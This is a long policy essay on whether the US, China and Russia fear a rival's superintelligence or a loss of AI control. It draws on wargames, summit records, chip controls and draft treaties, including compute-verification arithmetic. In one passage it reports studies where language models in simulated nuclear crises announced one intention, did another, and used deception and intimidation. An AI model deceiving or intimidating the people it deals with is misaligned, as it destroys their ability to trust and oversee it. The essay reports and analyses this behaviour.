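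The willingness to treat a Chinese attack as an act of war is also weak evidence that Americans would start a preventive war. The attack in the scenario killed 26 people. Advisers who would readily retaliate for that might still refuse to bomb a Chinese laboratory that was ahead of schedule but had killed nobody.

Many players doubted that the United States could respond effectively to a rogue AI. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could carry out a coordinated shutdown. Much of the necessary expertise was in private companies, and officials would have to rely on the owners of the affected networks for information. These gaps would also make diplomacy harder, because if American officials could not quickly establish that an AI had acted alone, they would have trouble proving it to Chinese officials, who might suspect an American weapon.

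### How far the results can be trusted

The 50 players in Robot Insurgency were seven current or former heads of agencies or other senior principals, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely between groups. Eleven of the 12 players in the third group were analysts, while all 11 in the fourth had worked in government. RAND invited some officials because they had shown interest in AI, so the groups were probably readier to take AGI seriously than an ordinary cabinet.

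The designers also influence what players consider. RAND supplies the courses of action for discussion, and made small changes to them between runs of Robot Insurgency. It deliberately emphasised loss of control in that scenario. The second turn is written in advance, so a reckless decision in the first does not make the fictional world more dangerous. Players can still think of new options, and their arguments are informative, but a group's discussion of an option is not good evidence that a government would have thought of it.

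Small numbers of runs are especially poor at measuring the risk of war. If one group in 20 would recommend an attack, there is about a 74 percent chance that none of six groups would do so. Six peaceful games therefore give little reason to rule out a one-in-20 chance of war between nuclear powers, which would be an appalling risk. A pattern that appears in all four runs of a scenario can also mislead, since this would happen one time in 16 even if only half of all such groups behaved that way.

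Girven describes the purpose of RAND's exercises as preparedness, and RAND does not present them as forecasts. The analysts use notes from each discussion to identify missing information, capabilities and plans. Smith and colleagues say that judging which policies are best will have to wait until a scenario has been run enough times to show trends. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that the value of a wargame lies partly in how and why players reach their decisions, especially when organisers run it only once or twice. By that standard, the most useful result from Two Moonshots is the players' reasons for disagreeing, rather than how many held each view.

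An exercise with a real opponent can reveal misunderstandings that an exercise among American advisers cannot. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation with an American team and a Chinese team. The Americans thought they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A similar misreading could easily happen in a race to superintelligence, though Swaine's account is not about one. If the United States moved its AI companies' computers to protected sites because it feared theft, China might see the move as preparation for a bid for dominance.

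For years, researchers have played games about AI futures in which several actors compete. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes lessons from 30 events and recommends role play for finding critical decision points and gaps in research. Later games have simulated races between the United States and China and between companies such as Alphabet and Baidu. In one tabletop game, conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. Players can therefore imagine the higher rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder, but they don't face the nuclear retaliation that might follow real strikes.

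### What a survey would have to ask

Surveys can reach far more people than wargames can, but respondents have less reason to think through the consequences of their answers. The War on the Rocks article suggests that wargames may be more realistic because players' decisions have consequences within the game. A survey respondent can take a few seconds to support sabotaging a Chinese laboratory, without considering how China might react.

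The 2023 survey of AI experts on how much AI might speed up technological progress is relevant to whether a decisive lead is possible, but the respondents do not make military decisions. A government could agree with them and still decide that sabotage was too dangerous, or disagree and attack anyway for fear of being wrong.

Support for limits on superintelligence is also hard to interpret unless respondents explain what they fear. One person might want a treaty because it would stop China, and another because it would stop everyone. Both would say yes to international limits, but they might disagree about limits on their own country. Counting them together would overstate support for an agreement that restrained both sides.

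An experiment could separate these motives by telling all respondents that a rival government was about to build superintelligence, then telling half that the rival would keep it under control and the other half that the rival would probably lose control of it. Researchers could then ask both groups whether they supported sabotage, a ban covering both countries, or a national programme to build it first. The most revealing question would be whether their own country should build superintelligence after its rival had stopped. People who feared loss of control would still want to hold back, while those who feared only domination by the rival would have little reason to object.

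With 500 people in each group and opinion fairly evenly divided, a difference of less than about six percentage points could easily be due to chance. Officials are harder to recruit, and a random sample of 50 would have a margin of error of about 14 points even if they answered candidly. The question would also need to mention the risk of retaliation. Otherwise it would measure how much people disliked a rival's success rather than whether they would risk a war to prevent it.

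### Crises played by language models

Researchers can simulate a crisis with language models many more times than they could with busy officials. This would make rare decisions easier to observe, although the decisions would be the models' own. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) reports what he calls "sobering" results from simulated confrontations between two fictional nuclear powers with roughly Cold War capabilities, over issues such as scarce resources, disputed territory or a crumbling alliance. The models could announce one intention and then do something else, and could remember when an opponent had shocked them. They produced about 760,000 words of strategic reasoning and tried both deception and intimidation.

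An AI model that bluffs in a fictional crisis may have learned to do so from the many books and articles about bluffing in real ones. Unlike a national leader, it does not risk losing cities or answer to voters. Its choices would matter directly if a government asked it for advice or let it make decisions, but they cannot replace evidence about how Chinese or American leaders would respond to a rival's superintelligence.

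It is also not yet known why models escalate when they do, according to *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), which used AI players for two nuclear-armed countries with a bitter border dispute. The cause might be the model itself, the goal it receives, or the way the game describes the crisis. If an analyst changed all three at once, they could not tell whether a more peaceful result came from a more cautious model or from gentler instructions.

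The problem gets worse when a language model also acts as umpire. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that models then determine both what each side attempts and what happens in the simulated world. A war could start because the umpire interpreted an ambiguous move as an attack, even if neither player had intended one. Matlin argues that nobody should use such games to inform military plans or crisis decisions without a safety case that others can audit. Matlin also argues that open-ended wargames are best used for now to stress-test the AI agents that might influence those decisions.

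## What governments have said and done about superintelligence

Governments have acted on worries about each other's AI since at least 2022, when the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips. Their actions are better evidence of what they fear than the advice players give in a wargame, but almost any single action fits more than one motive. A government that blocks chip sales might fear a rival's superintelligence, or it might just want its own army to have better computers than the rival's.

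The sacrifices a government is willing to make help to distinguish its motives. If it feared domination by a rival, it would try to hold back that rival's most advanced AI projects even if its own companies lost money. If it feared losing control of AI, it would restrain its own laboratories too. If its motive were ordinary commercial and military competition, it would bargain over AI much as it does over tariffs. Officials within the same government also disagree, so most of the record reflects a mixture of motives.

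### The American race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence. The commission wanted Congress to give AI and data centre companies long-term contracts, and the defence secretary to give their supplies priority. The comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests fear of domination, since the United States began building an atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. But the commission can only advise, and Congress did not create the programme.

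President Trump's administration used the same comparison in November 2025 for its Genesis Mission, which has the much more ordinary goal of speeding up scientific research with AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, was blunter about rivals and called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". American officials probably meant market share and military strength rather than ruling the world, but Chinese officials could not be sure of that, or of what a later president would want.

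By mid-September 2026, Trump had written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The same month, according to the Associated Press, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". A leader who holds both views has a strong reason to race. In a game where two states each choose between racing and restraint, a state that considers the risk of losing control close to zero does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

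Trump then became more cautious. On October 4 he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

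Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the administration sees AI as a security problem, but does not show which danger worries it most. Trump would accept safety measures only if they did not threaten the American lead over China, which suggests that he cares more about staying ahead than about losing control of AI.

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or "SI", as its name for AI in general. So when American officials say they have discussed super intelligence with China, they may mean systems that companies already sell.

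### Chip controls as a form of denial

Export controls on chips are the most important step the United States has taken to slow Chinese AI. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It said China was using such technology for military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, and for human rights abuses. It did not mention superintelligence. But three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

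This policy is fairly consistent with a fear of domination. Burdette and Demelash analysed an attack to preserve a monopoly. The United States has tried to preserve its lead peacefully, by restricting exports, which risks far less than bombing a data centre.

In December 2025, Trump made an exception to US chip export controls, agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and give the US government a quarter of the proceeds. The government would be unlikely to allow these sales if it believed that chips would decide which country ruled the world. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, which is a reasonable commercial strategy if the competition will last for decades.

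In November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Renting had been an obvious gap in the controls, since Chinese companies could use chips abroad that they could not import. The H200 remained the best chip that China could buy under licence.

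Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American lead in AI was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models that attackers were already using to break into computers. This is a concern about a rival's AI, but cyberattacks are a much smaller threat than permanent subjugation.

China's response to the controls also suggests that its leaders may not expect AGI to settle the contest within a few years. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as Chinese companies tried to build their own chips, though he thought the companies were probably many years behind. Leaders who expected AGI to be decisive that soon would have good reason to buy every chip on offer, but China's leaders seem to have accepted slower progress for now so that they can become independent. However, Bessent had an interest in making the sales look harmless, and Chinese companies may have needed fewer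 chips at home because they could rent them abroad.

China has retaliated with trade restrictions of its own. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, then suspended most of them for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce. Both governments were bargaining with supplies of critical technology. This is ordinary competition, although a government more afraid of a rival's superintelligence could later use the same controls.

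### When Washington restrained its own companies

The clearest sign that a government fears something besides losing the race is that it is willing to interfere with its own leading companies. The Trump administration has done this at least once. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that the administration pressured Anthropic to disable two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide because of a hacking incident linked to China. Officials apparently feared that Chinese users might misuse American AI. Disabling an American product would have done little to help a government worried about a rival's own superintelligence.

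The reported request about cryptography is harder to interpret. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which both makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on December 5, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models.

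The agency may have made this request to protect American secrets or to read other countries' secrets before they changed their codes. Its mission covers both, and it may well have wanted both. The second motive bears on fear of domination, because a state that alone could break its rivals' encryption might read their military orders and steal their AI models.

The request has little to do with AI escaping human control. It also applied to only two American companies and did nothing to stop Chinese researchers from finding the same weaknesses. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody could assume such discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause would give the agency some time but not a lasting advantage.

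### How Chinese officials talk about AI

Chinese policy treats AI mainly as a technology that will strengthen the economy over many years. The government's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets, including more than 70 percent for AI-powered devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A government that expected a single invention to be decisive would care less about widespread adoption. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and Mazarr reads Chinese official thinking the same way.

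China's public plans are weak evidence about any secret ones, because a government racing to build superintelligence would have good reason to talk about factories instead. But the slow H200 orders also suggest that China isn't racing, and a project on the scale of America's largest data centres would be hard to hide.

China's official statements focus more on losing control of AI. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2024, warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. In March of that year, leading Chinese computer scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in calling for limits on AI that can copy or improve itself without human approval.

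Xi expressed a milder version of this concern in talks with Trump at the White House on September 24. According to *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), an account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, he said the two countries should use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, and should work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. In the same account, Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. Ten days earlier he had been calling the danger of extinction a hoax, so either he had softened or Xinhua had chosen his most agreeable remarks.

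In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's leading theoretical journal, published an essay on an intelligence explosion. Delaney had expected Chinese scepticism about superintelligence to reduce any fear of American domination, but the idea of an intelligence explosion is now at least discussed in a journal that party officials read. One essay does not establish what Xi believes, and the party's journals publish arguments that never become policy. Still, American analysts should be less confident than they were in 2025 that Beijing would have no theory to explain a sudden breakthrough.

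The closest a Chinese official has come to stating a fear of domination was when Wang Yi, the foreign minister, explained the September summit. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reported him as saying that fairness between the two countries meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". Wang was describing the relationship as a whole, though the phrase also fits what China should fear from an American superintelligence. His briefing also covered trade and fentanyl, and Chinese diplomats were making similar complaints about American hegemony long before anyone worried about AGI.

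According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They expected more American controls and thought these would only push Chinese companies to become self-reliant. If China's leaders share this view, they may feel little pressure to resort to sabotage.

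Xi's calls for coordination also serve China's interests, because China is behind the United States. If both sides slowed down, the United States would give up more, and shared safety research would help Chinese companies as well as American ones. His statements therefore fit both fear of losing control and ordinary self-interest. A better test of his motives would be whether he accepted a limit that hurt China's own laboratories, and he has not publicly offered one. Trump has the opposite incentive, since global rules would restrain the leading country most, and he has opposed them.

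### Two accounts of the same summits

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Beijing meeting followed a series of hostile American acts. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed sanctions on Chinese companies and a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Chinese groups were stealing American companies' best AI on an industrial scale. The leaders still agreed in Beijing to build what both called a constructive relationship of strategic stability. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the meeting with making discussion of AI more pragmatic.

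The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that by September, concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda. The Washington Examiner quoted Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, who expected the two sides to try to agree on some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

The United States and China agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published the American record, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) sets out its terms on AI. Xinhua published the Chinese record, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh.

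The November meeting produced no comparable pair of lists on AI. The American account comes from what Trump and Bessent said after they got home. The Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which China's government posted on its website.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| September: the talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
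| September: next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| September: the channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| September: terminology | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | No such agreement, and the term does not appear |
| November: safety | The leaders agreed to make AI safety rules together | Xi urged more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks |
| November: military use | Humans must be involved, and AI must not act alone in major military actions | AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of military decisions |

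The two governments' September accounts agree on all practical matters, and neither limits what anyone may build. But the governments could not agree even on what to call the technology.

Before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. Neither government has explained what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, added that it was unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other. They might report only major cyberattacks, or they might also have to report a laboratory's loss of control over an experimental model, which a government would be very reluctant to disclose to a rival.

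Even a vague channel could be valuable. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, players who blamed China for a rogue AI's attack favoured treating it as an act of war, and a quick call to Beijing might have changed their minds. The channel is therefore better suited to addressing fear of losing control than fear of domination, since it would not reassure a Chinese government worried about American AI working as its owners intended.

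CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the US and Chinese governments would also speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs. Analysts thought the new working groups could still help keep disputes from escalating. Kratsios stressed that the United States had conceded little. He welcomed dialogue but rejected any move towards global governance, which he called "a globalist scheme of control".

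### The November understanding

The new American chip restrictions came on Monday, November 16, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that Thursday. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two held hands and hugged briefly, but that AI chips and export controls remained in dispute. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into a definition.

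The day after he spoke against global regulation, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. The two positions are compatible if he wants only the strongest countries to write the rules. That would also suit him if he does not want smaller countries telling American companies what to do.

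Bessent gave the most detail. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that no "major military operation" should begin unless a human is involved. The second version is much more permissive. It would let a general approve an offensive in the morning and have AI choose ten thousand targets by the evening, while under the first version a drone could not choose even its own target.

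The word "involvement" is also weak, because it covers an officer who presses a button every time an AI recommends it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. The agreement is less precise than what Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

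China's account leaves it uncertain whether the two sides reached a specific military agreement. Xi's statement that AI should always remain under human control is consistent with Bessent's description, but it is also compatible with letting software choose targets. Xinhua attributed that statement to Xi alone, while it described the plan for a broader action programme as something both sides had agreed. Bessent may have presented a friendly exchange as an agreement, or China may have preferred not to publicise a promise about its armed forces. Until both governments publish the same wording, it is safer to call this an understanding that the United States has described.

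The understanding fits a fear of losing control, in the limited sense that neither leader wants a machine to start a war. Militaries usually want human control anyway, since commanders dislike weapons that act without orders. The understanding doesn't protect either country from domination by the other, because a government could keep a human in charge of every decision and still use superintelligence to find and destroy its rival's missiles.

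The timing also fits poorly with the idea that shared fear was pushing the two countries towards mutual restraint. The United States tightened the chip controls meant to hold China back, and three days later discussed guardrails with China. Bessent saw no contradiction. He said that the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", which its terms indeed did not cover. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington to test the truce.

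Economic bargaining took up much of these meetings. The title of the White House's record of the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), suggests what the administration most wanted voters to notice. The leaders discussed tariffs on farm products, which would have been odd if either had believed he was months from permanent defeat. A fourth meeting was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

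### Russia

Vladimir Putin expressed the fear of domination years before Trump did, and his statement of it is the best known. In September 2017 he told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly on AI, and promised that if Russia became the leader it would share its knowledge, as it did with nuclear technology. Russia was unlikely to become the leader, so the promise committed it to little.

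Putin returned to the subject in 2023, when he called a foreign monopoly on AI in Russia unacceptable and dangerous. By then his complaint was largely that Western systems reflected Western values and ignored Russian culture. This is a fear of foreign influence, which is possible without superintelligence, though superintelligence might make it much worse.

There is little sign that Putin has acted on his 2017 prediction. Russian companies are well behind those of the United States and China, and the war in Ukraine has taken money, chips and programmers that a serious national project would need. Delaney thought this weakness might lead Russia to resort to sabotage, but its response to American missile defence suggests otherwise. When Russia feared for its deterrent, it built the Poseidon torpedo as another way to retaliate and did not sabotage the American programme.

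### Threats, sabotage and bombed data centres

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly threatened to attack a rival's project because it might produce superintelligence, although the MAIM proposal predicted such threats. There also seems to be no publicly attributed case of a state sabotaging a project for that reason.

Governments have accused rival states of spying on AI companies. Theft of the kind Kratsios alleged would help China catch up, but it would also give China a reason not to sabotage the laboratories it steals from, because a disabled laboratory produces nothing new to steal. A Chinese government that got much of its progress from American models would lose by disabling the companies that make them, unless it thought one of them was about to take a permanent lead.

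Data centres have already been attacked in war. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon. The attacks disrupted cloud services for ordinary Amazon customers. Iranian media linked the sites to American military and intelligence work. The attacks were retaliation against American interests in the Gulf, and nothing suggests that Iran was trying to slow AI development.

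The following month Iran's Revolutionary Guards came closer to threatening a frontier project. They released a video showing the site of Stargate UAE, a huge AI data centre planned for OpenAI and others in Abu Dhabi, and threatened to destroy such facilities if the United States attacked Iran's power plants. A saboteur worried about superintelligence would choose the same target, but Iran was trying to protect its electricity supply and picked something that Americans and their Gulf partners valued.

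These episodes weaken the argument that data centres are too civilian for a state to bomb. They are much weaker evidence about a peacetime attack on American or Chinese soil, because Iran was already at war and struck sites in countries that had no nuclear weapons. Most attacks on nuclear programmes fit the same pattern. But in a war over Taiwan, either side might bomb data centres for ordinary military reasons, and the victim might reasonably conclude that the purpose was to win the AI race.

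### How much to read into the silence

The lack of public threats is a problem for the view that mutual sabotage already deters a bid for dominance. An unstated threat can deter only if the other side guesses it. Governments may have passed warnings in private, as the Soviet Union did in 1969 when it sounded out an American official about attacking China. Historians learned the details much later.

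Covert sabotage could also remain hidden for a long time. The Stuxnet worm had been damaging Iranian centrifuges for about a year when outside researchers discovered it in 2010. Broken centrifuges are easier to notice than an AI training run with slightly disappointing results. A company that found a saboteur might keep quiet to protect its share price, and its government might do the same to avoid having to respond.

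Suppose an analyst thinks it is 50 percent likely that China's leaders privately fear American domination through AI. If they do, the analyst sees a 15 percent chance that they would have publicly threatened an American project by now, and a 5 percent chance that they would have committed sabotage that outsiders discovered. There would then be an 80 percent chance of seeing neither even if the fear is real, so seeing neither should lower the analyst's estimate only from 50 to about 44 percent.

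The other reason for caution is that until recently many officials regarded superintelligence as science fiction. A government does not threaten to bomb something it thinks will never exist, so past restraint shows little about what governments would do if they came to believe in superintelligence. Trump's remarks in 2026 and the *Qiushi* essay suggest that this view may be changing, though neither proves that a government has accepted the idea.

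Silence would be stronger evidence that a rival is not afraid if it followed an event that should frighten that rival. If an American company announced that its AI was now improving itself without human help, a fearful China might have only a 30 percent chance of going a year without any visible threat or sabotage. If the year passed quietly, the analyst who began with a 50 percent estimate that China was fearful should lower it to about 23 percent. No company has yet announced that step, so governments have not had to react to it.

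## What kind of international arrangement this fear would produce

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 as confidence-building rather than arms control, because it sets no limits and has no verification or enforcement. A government seriously afraid of a rival's superintelligence would want much more, and its demands would depend on whether it feared domination or loss of control.

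### What frightened governments would want

A government that feared domination would want to limit its strongest rival's lead. If AI capability doubled every month, a leader nine months ahead would have to pause development for eight months to shrink its advantage from about 500-fold to twofold.

Countries too weak to dominate anyone would not need to join the arrangement. Its members would have good reason to keep advanced AI away from those countries, since each new contender would be another state to watch. No court can compel a superpower to obey, so each member would rely on early warning of a breakout and on its own ability to threaten or sabotage the offender.

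A government that feared losing control of AI would want to limit how capable anyone's AI became, starting with the most advanced systems, which would probably become dangerous first. It would also share safety research, even with enemies.

| | If governments fear domination | If governments fear losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The few states that could win | Every state that could build dangerous AI |
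| Limit | The leader's margin over its rivals | The capability of anyone's AI |
| Warning sign | One member dashes ahead | Any project nears the limit |
| Enforcement | Threats between the strongest members | Pressure or force against any violator |
| Safety research | Secret if it makes AI a better weapon | Shared |
| Weaker states | Denied the technology | Under the same limits as the leaders |

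This contrast weakens if AI improves very fast. If capability doubled every week, a project with even a four-week lead would be 16 times as capable as its rival, and no inspector could measure two secret projects closely enough to show that they were equally capable. A government that feared only domination might then prefer that nobody build superintelligence, because a complete stop would be easier to check than equal capability.

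### A cartel of the leading powers

In Perry World House's 2025 collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" that would have few members and restrict outsiders, which is what fear of domination would suggest. They think inspecting AI in general would expose too many secrets, so the cartel would put no limits on AI itself and would try to keep its military uses easy to recognise.

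The arrangement's members would be leading states and companies. They would put digital watermarks in military AI, run it on distinctive hardware or isolated networks, and make its decisions open to human review. Regular audits would check compliance. Outsiders would have to adopt the same standards to get advanced military AI from a member. The Nuclear Suppliers Group works similarly, and it kept sensitive technology from India until it granted a contested exemption in 2008.

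Governments have made military technology easier to recognise in the past. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. Later they put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground, so an observer could tell them apart. Companies might cooperate too, because governments are large customers. The American chemical industry joined the inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

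The cartel might make an ordinary arms race less deceptive, but it would do little about superintelligence, since a company could build the most powerful AI in the world without putting it in a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their scheme would fail if the first state to reach AGI gained a massive advantage, or if a cheater could keep a large lead secret for long. A government afraid of a decisive strategic advantage expects exactly that, so the cartel is most workable when fear of domination is mild.

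### Banning superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman would ban projects to build superintelligence and leave most other AI alone. Countries would use satellites and other national intelligence to look for the enormous data centres such a project needs, with whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips as further checks. They expect little need for enforcement, because breaking the ban would restart a race both sides dread, and the danger of war might be enough to deter cheating.

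Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. In their example, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold is this low because they assume that mutual restraint is five times as good as winning. In the two-state game with a 10 percent risk of losing control, each state had to be 90 percent sure that the other would hold back. Leaders who think they could control superintelligence would therefore need much better inspections than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

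*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed ban in a full draft treaty of 15 articles. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers fear above all that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That limit is below what companies were already using in 2025, since the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much to train its V3 model. People could keep using existing models, but research towards more capable general AI would be illegal.

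The United States and China would initially be the only members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. Countries outside the agreement could not get AI chips. The parties would normally begin with sanctions against a violator and could go on to "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. A party could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

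The drafters based this treaty on fear of losing control, but its two-country leadership, denial of chips to outsiders and reliance on force are also what fear of domination would predict. These features seem to reflect who has power over AI more than which danger worries the drafters. A better test of motive is whether the leading countries must stop too. This draft requires them to, and Scher and colleagues openly accept that the United States would give up its lead.

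The procedures undermine this equality, though. Inspecting a suspicious site requires the consent of every council member, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. A formal finding that either country had cheated would require that country's vote. Each would still have its own spies, all the data collected by the agreement's technical staff, and tips from whistleblowers, to whom the parties would offer asylum.

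Each superpower could also attack first and let the council review the attack afterwards. The parties would promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation, but it's hard to imagine either superpower keeping that promise after losing a data centre. Between the two superpowers, the ban would therefore depend on much the same threat as MAIM does.

### Verification by counting chips

Counting chips is practical because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. Under the MIRI draft, governments would have 120 days to put every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites. Nvidia introduced the H100 chip in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

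Governments would report where the chips were, update the list every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Secure controls inside the chips could eventually let inspectors check this remotely, but might take two to five years to develop.

A country might still hide some chips, so its rivals would want to know how long a secret project would take:

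Time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

Suppose a dangerous model needs 5×10²⁶ operations, 500 times the draft's limit. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak rate in 16-bit arithmetic performs roughly 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that speed, 10,000 hidden chips would take about four years, and 100,000 would take about 145 days.

These times now overstate how long a cheater would need. Scher and colleagues assume that a cheater would use faster 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak rate, which gives about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per H100. The same run would then take 19 months on 10,000 H100s, or 58 days on 100,000. With the same numbers of newer chips that are three times as fast, it would take about six months or 19 days.

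The size of the hidden site matters as much as the speed. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but are unsure about one with 1,000. With 1,000 H100s, the run would take almost 16 years, so a site small enough to stay hidden would at first be too slow to matter.

Better algorithms would change that. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a run that takes 10,000 H100s 19 months with today's methods would take about six months with next year's methods and two months with the following year's. After three years, 1,000 hidden H100s could finish the same run in seven months instead of 16 years. A cheater facing the original four-year run might even finish sooner by waiting 16 months for better methods,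 because the run would then take 11 months, for a total of 27.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training about seven times more efficient, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The threefold estimate dates from 2024, and progress may be faster now that AI does so much of the research.

Any fixed limit on training would soon be out of date. Under an early draft by Miotti and Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). But if algorithms kept improving, the limit would eventually have to cover ordinary home computers, which is the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well.

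It was reasonable in 2025 to think governments could keep track of AI researchers, because the leading companies had only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred were essential. But inspectors can't interview AI systems or rely on them as whistleblowers in the same way, and chips that appear to be running an old model might be running thousands of automated researchers. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could substantially automate its own development, an agreement would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them, which would require more intrusive inspections. An agreement signed now would probably need those inspections from the start.

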